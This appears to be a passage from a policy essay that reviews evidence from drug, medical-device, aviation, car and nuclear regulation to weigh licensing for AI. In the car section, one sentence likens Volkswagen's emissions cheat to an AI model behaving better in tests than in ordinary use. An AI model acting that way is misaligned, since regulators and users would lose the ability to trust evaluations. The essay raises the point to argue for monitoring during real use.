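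Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster review was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to patients. They calculated that the combined gain was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that were submitted under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Assuming that faster review was responsible for all these withdrawals and that the drugs had helped nobody, they estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life.

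The benefit was therefore at least two and a half times the harm. But Philipson and colleagues estimated the benefit from drug sales, so their figure depends on patients and doctors knowing what drugs are worth. Their estimate of the harm covers only withdrawn drugs, not dangerous ones that stayed on sale with a new warning. Those drugs would need to have caused the loss of at least another 84,000 years of life to reverse the conclusion, which seems unlikely but possible.

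Deadlines may also lead reviewers to rush. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the first version of the paper, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates of safety problems as 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. The difference is still large, but it depends on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the drugs approved near a deadline had been as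 safe as the rest, about 4 of them would have had problems instead of 13.

Rushed reviews may not be the only reason that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. Reviewers probably take longest over drugs with doubtful evidence, so risky drugs may be more likely to reach the deadline. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticised a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and others for leaving out obvious factors of this kind and for several clear errors in the data. (Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, the agency whose work was being criticised.) The evidence is a reason for caution about giving an AI agency fixed deadlines, but it doesn't show that deadlines did more harm than good. An agency could reduce the risk by allowing extra time for difficult cases.

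### Medical devices

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes. Makers of class III devices, such as heart valves, normally have to prove in clinical trials that the devices are safe and effective. Makers of most class II devices, such as infusion pumps, just have to show that the product is equivalent to one already on the market. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need only registration and basic quality controls.

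*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to make a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months longer for approval than the companies that followed, or about 28 months instead of 21. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

Reviews became faster after the FDA published guidelines on how to test a type of device, which suggests that pioneers were waiting while officials worked out what evidence to ask for. The technology's newness had little to do with the delay. Later companies benefited from the officials' work without having to wait for it. The first developer to apply for an AI licence could face the same delay, and publishing the agency's tests before the first application arrives would help.

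The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of medical device to a lower regulatory class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared device types that the agency moved with similar types that it didn't. After the move, companies developed more and better new technologies, with the largest increases among small firms and firms with little experience of regulation. More firms entered the market, and medical procedures using the devices became cheaper.

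Rogers found no measurable rise in serious injuries and deaths, and for some types of device the number of reported problems fell. Liability may explain this. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients generally can't sue over the design of a device that has gone through full approval. A manufacturer whose device moves from class III to class II loses that protection, so it has a new reason to be careful. Approval had partly replaced liability here, whereas Shavell's theory suggests that using both is often best. Congress could avoid the problem in an AI law by stating that a licence does not protect the developer from lawsuits.

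These results are strong evidence that approval rules can slow innovation and keep firms out. But the FDA usually relaxes the rules for established devices whose risks it understands well. Relaxing them might be much more dangerous for a new type of device, or for an AI model with unfamiliar abilities.

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, asked how much testing is best. Using data from 2004 to 2013, they studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. American companies often launched their stents in Europe first because European rules required less evidence.

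| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved stents | Private certification bodies | The FDA |
| What the maker had to show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Stents available to the average doctor | 39 | 11 |
| Stents with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in Europe | 85% |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280, for stents sold only in Europe | 1,313 |

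Stents sold in both markets also reached European doctors ten months earlier. European doctors had far more choice, but this mattered less than it seems, because the 81% of European stent models that never reached the United States made up only 23% of the stents they used.

European doctors could read the results of American trials, which let Grennan and Town measure the value of the extra testing. When a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe gradually rose and became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning that it worked. Stents that were not in American trials showed neither change, even though doctors used them regularly. No system linked the stents to what later happened to patients, so doctors had little chance to learn from experience.

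Grennan and Town used these patterns to estimate how doctors and patients would respond to other rules. The total benefit was highest when trials lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and the American rules were statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Europe could have gained 3 to 7% by requiring more testing, even though it already benefited from American trials. If the United States had tested as little as Europe, Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off.

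Without any testing, the European stent market would have shrunk significantly, because doctors would have been unwilling to use stents of unknown quality. Akerlof's theory of used cars predicts this effect, which is some of the best evidence that an approval rule can increase an industry's sales.

The study can't show what would happen without any safety rules, because both regulators required evidence of safety. It also uses only simple assumptions about how companies would respond to different rules, and it might not count a cost that discouraged someone from inventing a better stent. Its findings may not apply to other products, because doctors who implant stents follow the published trials closely and other buyers may pay less attention.

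The best policy also depends on how much people can learn after approval. Grennan and Town estimate a further gain of 15 to 18% if hospitals could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost. Some trials could then be shorter. AI companies already record much of what customers do with their models, so monitoring might replace more of the testing than it could for stents. But monitoring would detect a catastrophe too late to help.

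### A larger industry with fewer drugs per dollar

The American drug industry has grown a great deal since 1962. Peltzman put spending on drugs at $5 billion in 1970. In 2023, Americans spent about $450 billion on prescription drugs from pharmacies. Adjusted for inflation, that was roughly eleven times the 1970 figure, while the economy as a whole grew to a little over four times its 1970 size.

Drug research became much less productive in the same period. Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold in total. They called this "Eroom's law", spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

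The 1962 law explains only a small part of this decline. An 80-fold fall is a little more than six halvings, and Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the law doubled the cost of a new drug, which would account for about one of them. Later FDA demands for larger and longer trials probably account for more. According to figures Peltzman used, a typical drug before 1962 went from its first human trial to approval in about two years. That process now takes more than ten, though companies would have lengthened their trials somewhat anyway.

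Scannell and colleagues name stricter regulation as one of several causes of the decline in drug R&D efficiency. Another is that a new drug has to be better than all the old ones, many of which are now cheap and work well. A good new blood pressure pill is a much smaller commercial opportunity today than it would have been in 1960. The decline also seems to have stopped around 2010, without any large relaxation of the rules. The FDA approved 21 new drugs that year and 50 in 2024.

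The growth in sales is just as hard to attribute to regulation, because the population also became older and richer, prices rose, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover ordinary prescriptions in 2006. Proof that drugs work probably made insurers more willing to pay for them, just as proof that stents work made doctors more willing to use them, but nobody has a good estimate of how much this added to sales.

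### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Recent American reforms have mostly tried to make approval faster. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, including lower prices, and promised to decide on those drugs within one or two months. In November 2025 it described a new approval route for treatments designed for a single patient or a very small group, after doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. This partly answers Ball's complaint that the FDA's trials don't suit such treatments. In February 2026 the agency's leaders said one large trial instead of two, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval.

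Requiring one trial instead of two could save companies far more than a quicker approval decision, because trials take most of the time and money. It also increases the risk of approving a useless drug. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Without the second trial, regulators have to rely heavily on supporting evidence to identify useless drugs that passed the first by luck.

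In 2017 the European Union adopted stricter rules for medical devices that required more clinical evidence, a change that Grennan and Town's results support. Manufacturers complained of long waits and withdrew some products, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules.

It is too early to measure the effects of these reforms. The vouchers will be especially hard to evaluate because officials choose which drugs get one, and those drugs may differ from the rest in how promising or risky they are. If the FDA distributed some vouchers by lottery among qualified applicants, researchers could test whether a two-month review misses dangers that a ten-month review would catch.

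## Aviation and car making: growth under safety rules

Air travel became much safer as it grew under strict licensing rules. American car makers work under a lighter system, in which they certify their own designs.

### Five permissions

An airline passenger relies on five separate permissions, and the FAA can withdraw any of them:

| What needs permission | What the FAA checks | Nearest equivalent in AI |
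|---|---|---|
| The design | Analysis, ground tests and test flights | The trained model |
| The factory | A quality system that produces faithful copies of the design | The developer's training process and security |
| Each aircraft | That this one matches the design and is safe to operate | None needed, as copies of a model are identical |
| The airline | Maintenance, manuals and staff training | The company that offers the model to customers |
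| The pilots | Usually 1,500 hours of flying, a test on the aircraft type, and regular retests | The user |

The manufacturer does most of the work on the design. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights for the 737 MAX 10, which the FAA approved in October 2026 (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Once the FAA has audited a factory, the factory's owner can get a certificate for each finished aircraft "without further showing" (FAA, *Production Certificates*).

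The FAA has about 1,300 people to oversee nearly all American aircraft, engines and propellers, so it relies on manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf. This saves public money and draws on people who know the product well, but the company they are checking pays their salaries.

### One in a billion

Ball said the FAA asks for positive statements about parts, and Tegmark said regulators mainly want a number. The FAA asks for both, but the number doesn't cover the whole aircraft.

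The FAA's main rule on aircraft systems requires any failure that would kill several people to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guide to the rule, puts this at about one in a billion per hour of flight. The guide allows a failure that would kill or seriously injure only a few passengers about once in 10 million hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophe either, however reliable the part is.

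British regulators worked out the figure of one in a billion for Concorde in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit.

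The FAA therefore derived its number from a target for all the systems together, but applies it to one failure at a time. The agency says the figures are not goals for the accident rate. Manufacturers have to assess the systems together at the end, but they don't have to prove that the aircraft will crash less than once in a given number of hours. Other rules are closer to Ball's description, such as the requirement that an aircraft's structure withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect it to meet.

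Test flights can't confirm that a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per hour. The MAX 10's test flights total about 2,000 hours, which is 1/500,000 of a billion. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of components. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if both pumps depend on a cable that breaks once in 10 million hours, they will fail together about a thousand times as often. Manufacturers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure.

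AI developers have no such failure rates, and they would also struggle to find independent parts. If one copy of a model checks another's work, both may make the same mistake.

But when the FAA can't calculate a risk, it can require particular design features or demonstrations instead. It does this for much of the equipment used in emergency evacuations, because it found no way to estimate the probabilities involved. An AI agency could likewise require more than one safeguard between a user and a dangerous ability, even if nobody knew how often each safeguard failed.

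### Fewer deaths and more passengers

The risk of dying on a commercial flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported by MIT News. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022.

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970, according to the World Bank, and nearly 5 billion in 2025. At the 1968–77 death rate, about 14,000 of the 2025 passengers would have died, but ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 387 deaths that year.

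ICAO counted 91 more deaths in 2025 than in 2024, although the number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four. One crash caused 260 of the deaths. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts accidents differently and found eight fatal ones. The crashes of Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, which collided with an army helicopter over Washington, accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board. With so few accidents, one year's figures are weak evidence of a trend. ICAO's figures for 2025 give a rate of one death per 12.8 million passengers, close to the average for 2018–2022.

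Safety at US airlines has improved even faster. Barnett (2019) calculates that the risk of death per boarding fell by 98% between 1994–96 and 2007–15, to one in 127 million. The FAA had aimed for an 80% cut in the death rate by 2007.

It is hard to say how much of this the regulators achieved. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of public agencies, and these overlap. Engineers invented the devices that warn pilots about mountains and other aircraft, but regulators made every large airline install them. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and frighten customers.

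Airline passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die in the countries with the worst safety records as in those with the best. Barnett and Reig Torra grouped countries by those records, which accounts for some of the gap. But airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so design approval can't explain much of it. Training, maintenance, airports, national inspectors and wealth probably matter more. If AI is similar, a licence that covers only the AI model could miss much of the risk.

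### What Congress deregulated in 1978

Until 1978 an American airline also needed an economic licence. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which interstate routes each airline could fly and what it could charge. A new company had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start scheduled airlines on the main routes and approved none.

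The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls and left the FAA's safety rules in place. New airlines entered and fares fell. Fares had already been falling as jets replaced propeller aircraft, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the law's effect. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares in the early 1990s were about a fifth lower than they would have been under the old rules. American airlines carried about 275 million passengers in 1978 and more than 900 million in 2019.

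Accident rates kept falling, even though many people feared that airlines would compete by cutting maintenance. The fear had some basis. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that airlines, especially smaller ones, tended to have more accidents after less profitable years. Competition put pressure on profits, so safety inspectors had more work to do.

This history is strong evidence that licensing can hold an industry back when officials may refuse newcomers because the market already has enough firms. It also shows that new firms and lower prices are possible under strict safety rules. Both sides of the AI debate can misuse it, because Congress kept safety licensing throughout, so the history is not evidence against such licensing and does not show that it costs the industry nothing. A law on AI could make the same distinction by telling the agency to judge whether a model is safe and forbidding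 it to consider whether the market needs another one.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 entered service in 1968, and the MAX is its latest version. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX as a modification, which is quicker than getting a new design approved because many of the unchanged parts can stay under older rules. It also wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

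The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

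The rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this, but Boeing had classified a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's mistaken assumption kept MCAS out of the strictest category, so the one-in-a-billion standard never applied to it.

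Delegation made such an error harder to catch. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's engineers and managers.

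Delegation may not deserve all the blame. Prosecutors charged that Boeing misled the FAA about MCAS, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), and a government engineer given the same false information might have approved it too. The investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports, so in those cases the agency had the knowledge but did not use it. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle.

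The FAA was also slow to act after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The United States followed two days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. An agency that feared only being blamed for approving dangerous products would have acted sooner. But the FAA had already approved the MAX, and grounding it meant admitting a mistake and hurting a major exporter.

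In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA's 2024 guide also asks manufacturers to document their assumptions about how fast pilots will respond.

The reforms made approval much slower. Boeing had planned to deliver the MAX 7, the smallest version, in 2019, but the FAA (2026) did not certify it until August 3, 2026, after performing or directly reviewing much of the work on flight controls and human factors. It approved the MAX 10, the last version, in October. By then Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, so the delay had not driven most customers away. Airlines had few alternatives because Airbus had a queue of several years, whereas customers of an AI developer could switch to a rival within days.

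Boeing has also recovered some of its delegated powers. In 2019 the FAA took over the final check on each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*, reports that the two had similar findings. The FAA returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

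Comparing alternate weeks was a sensible test, though Boeing knew it was being compared and had good reason to be careful. The final check may also matter less than it seems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it, and the FAA, not Boeing, was issuing the certificates when that aircraft left the factory. The agency responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and has since raised the limit to 47. It now plans to have inspectors spend more time on the earlier stages of manufacturing, when they are more likely to notice a missing bolt.

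### The collapse in small aircraft

Small-aircraft manufacturing fared much worse under regulation. American manufacturers delivered 17,811 private and business aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, a fall of 95%. Cessna, the best-known manufacturer, stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986.

Manufacturers mostly blamed lawsuits. Their liability costs rose from about $24 million a year in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s, while sales were collapsing. Courts could hold a company responsible for an aircraft it had built thirty years earlier. The manufacturer Beech examined 203 crashes that had led to claims against it. Federal investigators had attributed none of the crashes to design or manufacture, but the claims had cost Beech an average of $530,000 each.

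In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna went back to making small aircraft, and total deliveries tripled to about 2,800 in 2000. This is good evidence that liability had harmed the industry, though the economy was also booming. But deliveries were still a sixth of the 1978 figure, so other causes must have mattered too. Fuel and credit became expensive around 1980, the government cut subsidies for veterans' flying lessons, and aircraft from the industry's earlier boom lasted for decades and competed with new ones.

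Liability did not clearly make flying safer, either. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) used the 18-year limit as a natural experiment and found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14% once an aircraft's manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners who could no longer sue seem to have taken more care. They retired old aircraft, flew less at night and filed more flight plans.

Certification probably did not cause the collapse, because the approval rules did not suddenly become much stricter after 1978. It may well have slowed the recovery, because getting a new design approved costs a small company a lot relative to its sales. Cessna restarted with the 172, a design from the 1950s. Many new ideas appeared in kits, because people who build most of an aircraft themselves can fly it without an approved design. They also take more risk. The National Transportation Safety Board found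 that amateur-built aircraft made up about a tenth of the American private fleet in 2011 but had 21% of its fatal accidents. Some of that difference is due to the kind of people who choose to build and test their own aircraft.

The FAA has since moved partway towards the car makers' system. From 2004 it let manufacturers of very light aircraft declare that they met an industry standard, and in July 2025 it extended this to larger and faster aircraft. It will take some years to see whether new designs follow and whether deaths increase.

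This history weakens the argument against licensing AI on the ground that lawsuits are gentler on industry. Lawsuits were probably harsher in this case, because a manufacturer could not know when it had done enough. With a licence, a company at least knows what is enough, unless the law also exposes it to unlimited claims.

### Two makers of large airliners

Critics can also point out that Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners. Lockheed left the business in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Certification adds to the cost of entry, but development and production costs would keep most firms out under any rules. A new airliner costs $10 billion or more to develop, and a newcomer would have to sell hundreds before its factory became efficient.

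The Canadian company Bombardier got its C Series airliner certified, but the project had run far over budget and the United States was threatening heavy import duties. Bombardier gave Airbus control of the project in 2018 for a symbolic price. Approval has been a bigger obstacle for the Chinese manufacturer Comac. China certified the C919 in 2022, but in 2025 the European regulator said its own decision was still years away.

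Certification may do more to preserve old designs than to keep out new companies. Boeing had commercial reasons to modify a 1960s aircraft, and easier approval gave it another. An AI law with lighter tests for updates would encourage developers to call each new model an update.

### Cars without prior approval

Congress gave the federal government power over car design in 1966. Since then American manufacturers have certified their own cars, while European ones need a public authority's approval before they can sell a model. In 2023, road deaths were about 46 per million people in the European Union and about 122 per million in the United States. We can't tell from this gap whether approval makes cars safer, because Americans also drive more, use larger vehicles, and have fewer alternatives to driving.

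American vehicle safety standards have saved many lives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that safety technologies such as seat belts, airbags and stronger doors had saved about 613,000 people since 1960, including 27,621 in 2012 alone. The agency was judging its own work, and it counted some devices that manufacturers had introduced voluntarily. Still, the standards would have saved many lives even if the estimate were much too high.

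The same agency calculated that its standards added $839 to the cost of an average car in the 2001 model year. With about 17 million new vehicles a year, that comes to $14 billion annually. If the standards saved 20,000 people a year, each life saved cost about $700,000, at a time when the Transportation Department valued a life at $3 million.

The rules probably reduced car sales only slightly. The extra cost was about 4% of the price of a new car. If a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1%, manufacturers sold about 4% fewer cars, and the loss was smaller if buyers valued the added safety. This is the best evidence that binding rules on a product can do a lot of good without much damage to the industry, but it comes from a system without prior approval, so manufacturers avoided any losses from waiting for approval.

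Self-certification can fail too, because a regulator that checks cars only after they go on sale depends on somebody reporting the problem. General Motors sold cars for years with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its engineers knew of the fault about a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

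Prior approval might not have found the switch, though. American rules on exhaust fumes do require approval before sale, and Volkswagen got its diesel cars through by programming them to recognise an official test and run cleanly only during it. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring the fumes on ordinary roads. An AI model that behaves better in tests than in use might similarly need checks during ordinary use.

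### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

Peltzman, who blamed the 1962 drug law for the fall in new drugs, also criticized car safety rules. He argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that people who feel safer drive less carefully. Engineering studies implied that the equipment required by the rules should have cut the death rate of people in cars by about a fifth. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate what later death rates would have been without the rules, and found that the actual rate up to 1972 was about the same. He also found that deaths had shifted from people in cars towards pedestrians.

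The idea is plausible, but drivers would have to change their behaviour a great deal to offset a safety device's benefit completely. If a device halves an occupant's chance of dying in a crash, crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit. If crashes rise by 10%, occupant deaths still fall by 45%, though pedestrians face 10% more danger.

Peltzman's method also has the same weakness as his drug study, because it attributes to the law everything his model fails to predict. Leon Robertson pointed out that Peltzman's death figures included motorcycles and trucks, which the standards for cars did not cover. In 1981 Robertson compared cars on the road in the same years, some built before the standards and some after, and estimated that federal rules had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Older cars may have had worse drivers, but the comparison does not require a forecast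 of what traffic would have been like without the law.

Later studies found that riskier driving offset at most part of the safety gains. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some sign of riskier driving, but a large net reduction in deaths among people in cars. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states that made seat belts compulsory at different times. They found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had assumed, but no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car. The clearest evidence for Peltzman's argument comes from professional racing. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, but that the extra crashes did not cancel out the protection.

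Racing drivers gain a lot from taking risks and know exactly how safe their cars are, so safer cars should change their driving more than they change commuters' driving. Users of an approved AI model might be closer to the racing drivers. A law firm saves money each time it skips checking a model's work, and an official certificate would give it an excuse to skip more often.

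## Nuclear power: an industry that stalled under licensing

Nuclear power is the strongest counterexample to the claim that strictly licensed industries thrive. Altman nevertheless called its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), "a great analogy" for an AI agency at the 2023 Senate hearing (Mangu-Ward, 2024, *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*). According to President Trump's executive order on the NRC, the United States authorised 133 power reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of the reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation (Federal Register, 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

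The stall hurt the companies that build reactors much more than those that run them. Utilities kept finishing older projects for years. Nuclear plants still supplied about 20% of American electricity in 2019, down from a peak of 23% in 1995, according to Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*.

### How the NRC licenses a reactor

On the older of the two main licensing routes, a company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary design and a study of the site. NRC engineers check the safety analysis, an independent advisory committee gives its opinion, other staff review the environmental effects, and the Commission holds a public hearing. The company needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel into the finished plant.

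Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. It can get the site and the design approved in advance, and once the plant is built, the NRC checks that it matches what was approved. The NRC later added a third route that relies more on calculations of risk, and in May 2026 it proposed a fourth for very small reactors.

The limit that Tegmark cited in the 2025 debate, a chance of meltdown below one in 10,000 years, is guidance, not law. The Commission's 1986 policy on safety goals gave no figure for core damage, and its advisory committee proposed this one a year later, according to the NRC (1997). The Commission told its staff to use the safety goals in a general way and "not to make specific licensing decisions", NRC records show. In 2000 the commissioners refused to make preventing severe core damage a separate safety goal.

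Applicants instead have to meet detailed engineering rules. For example, after a pipe break, the emergency cooling must keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F. Companies therefore have much less freedom to choose their methods than Tegmark suggested, though the newer routes allow more.

If all of the roughly 94 American reactors exactly met the target, one would suffer core damage about every 106 years. The worldwide record is worse, since accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked the cores of five large reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Only Three Mile Island was under the NRC's rules, but the record is a reason to distrust calculated risks even in an industry that has measured how often its pumps fail.

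### Rules that changed during construction

American utilities in the 1970s often started pouring concrete before their engineers had finished the design, and the NRC kept adding requirements while they built. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that controlled safety systems. The NRC later ordered plants to separate and protect such cables. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it added many requirements for control rooms, instruments, training and emergency plans.

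The fire and the meltdown had revealed real faults, so many of these changes were justified. But a change can cost far more in a half-built plant than on a drawing, because workers have to tear out finished work while other crews wait.

The worst case was the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The new emergency rules required a workable evacuation plan for each reactor, but in 1983 Suffolk County concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in any plan. The owner had spent about $6 billion by the time it agreed to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

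In 1985 the NRC tightened its rule on imposing new requirements on existing plants. It now generally has to show that a new requirement would make a plant substantially safer and that the added safety would justify the cost. Designs that had not yet been built had less protection. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in 2006, then decided in 2009 that new designs must withstand the impact of a large airliner, and Westinghouse had to rework the building around the reactor.

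An AI developer would face less of this risk because training a model takes months rather than a decade. But an agency could still change the tests during an expensive training run. It could avoid most of that harm by setting the tests when training starts and changing them only if it learns of a serious new danger.

### What the cost studies found

Researchers usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives this figure for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. In the United States it rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after Three Mile Island, according to Pielke's summary of the data in *Can America Build Nuclear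 Again?* Costs rose much less in many other countries, and fell in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Costs also varied widely within the United States. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked. Its builders dealt with the same regulator and the same aftermath of Three Mile Island as the builders of plants that cost three times as much. Luck could explain one plant's low cost, but the gap suggests that management mattered a great deal.

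Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected the study's conclusion. They objected that overnight cost excludes interest, a large expense for a plant that takes ten years to build. They also argued that the French figures omit €10 billion of construction costs, or €33 billion with interest, out of a true total of €106 billion. They considered the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s, whose costs fell, a poor guide to modern ones. After 1970 only South Korea showed a decline, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.

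These are strong objections to the claim that costs need not rise, but weaker ones to the finding that American costs rose unusually fast. Including interest would probably make American costs look even worse compared with French costs, because American reactors took much longer to build.

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined where the American cost increase came from. Across 107 plants, overnight cost (construction cost excluding interest) more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four standard designs they followed, the first plant cost less than any built later.

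They then used a government database that divides the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in cost came from indirect costs, such as engineers at head office, supervisors on site and temporary buildings. The database's 1988 edition lists the causes as the spread of safety rules, rework after design changes, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. That list points strongly to regulation, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

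Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. The cost of its materials and labour more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety oversight that interfered with work on site, about 30% to research and redesign, and the other 40% to declining performance for other reasons, such as missing tools and materials.

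The 30% figure does not apply to a whole plant, because these direct costs made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. It also depends on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change, and it may be too low even for the containment building. The redesign introduced a cooling system that relies less on operators in an emergency, which is partly a safety measure, and it required a steel shell five times as thick. Safety rules may also have damaged morale and slowed work in ways that the model attributes to other causes. The study is good evidence that regulation was one of several large causes, but it doesn't show how those causes rank for the industry as a whole.

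### Weak demand, interest and cheap gas

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, fast enough to double in a decade. Growth then fell to 2 or 3% a year, so a utility that had planned to double its capacity in a decade needed only 20 to 35% more. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. Weak demand probably explains many of them, although safety rules were already getting stricter by then.

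Interest rates rose at the same time. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun a decade later. Delay adds more to the cost when rates are high. If a company spends $5 billion evenly over five years and pays 5% interest, the plant costs $5.7 billion by the time it opens. If construction takes ten years, or if the interest rate is 10%, the total is about $6.4 billion. If both happen, it is $8.4 billion. Much of the extra cost then comes from the combination of delay and high rates, so no study can divide it neatly between regulation and interest rates.

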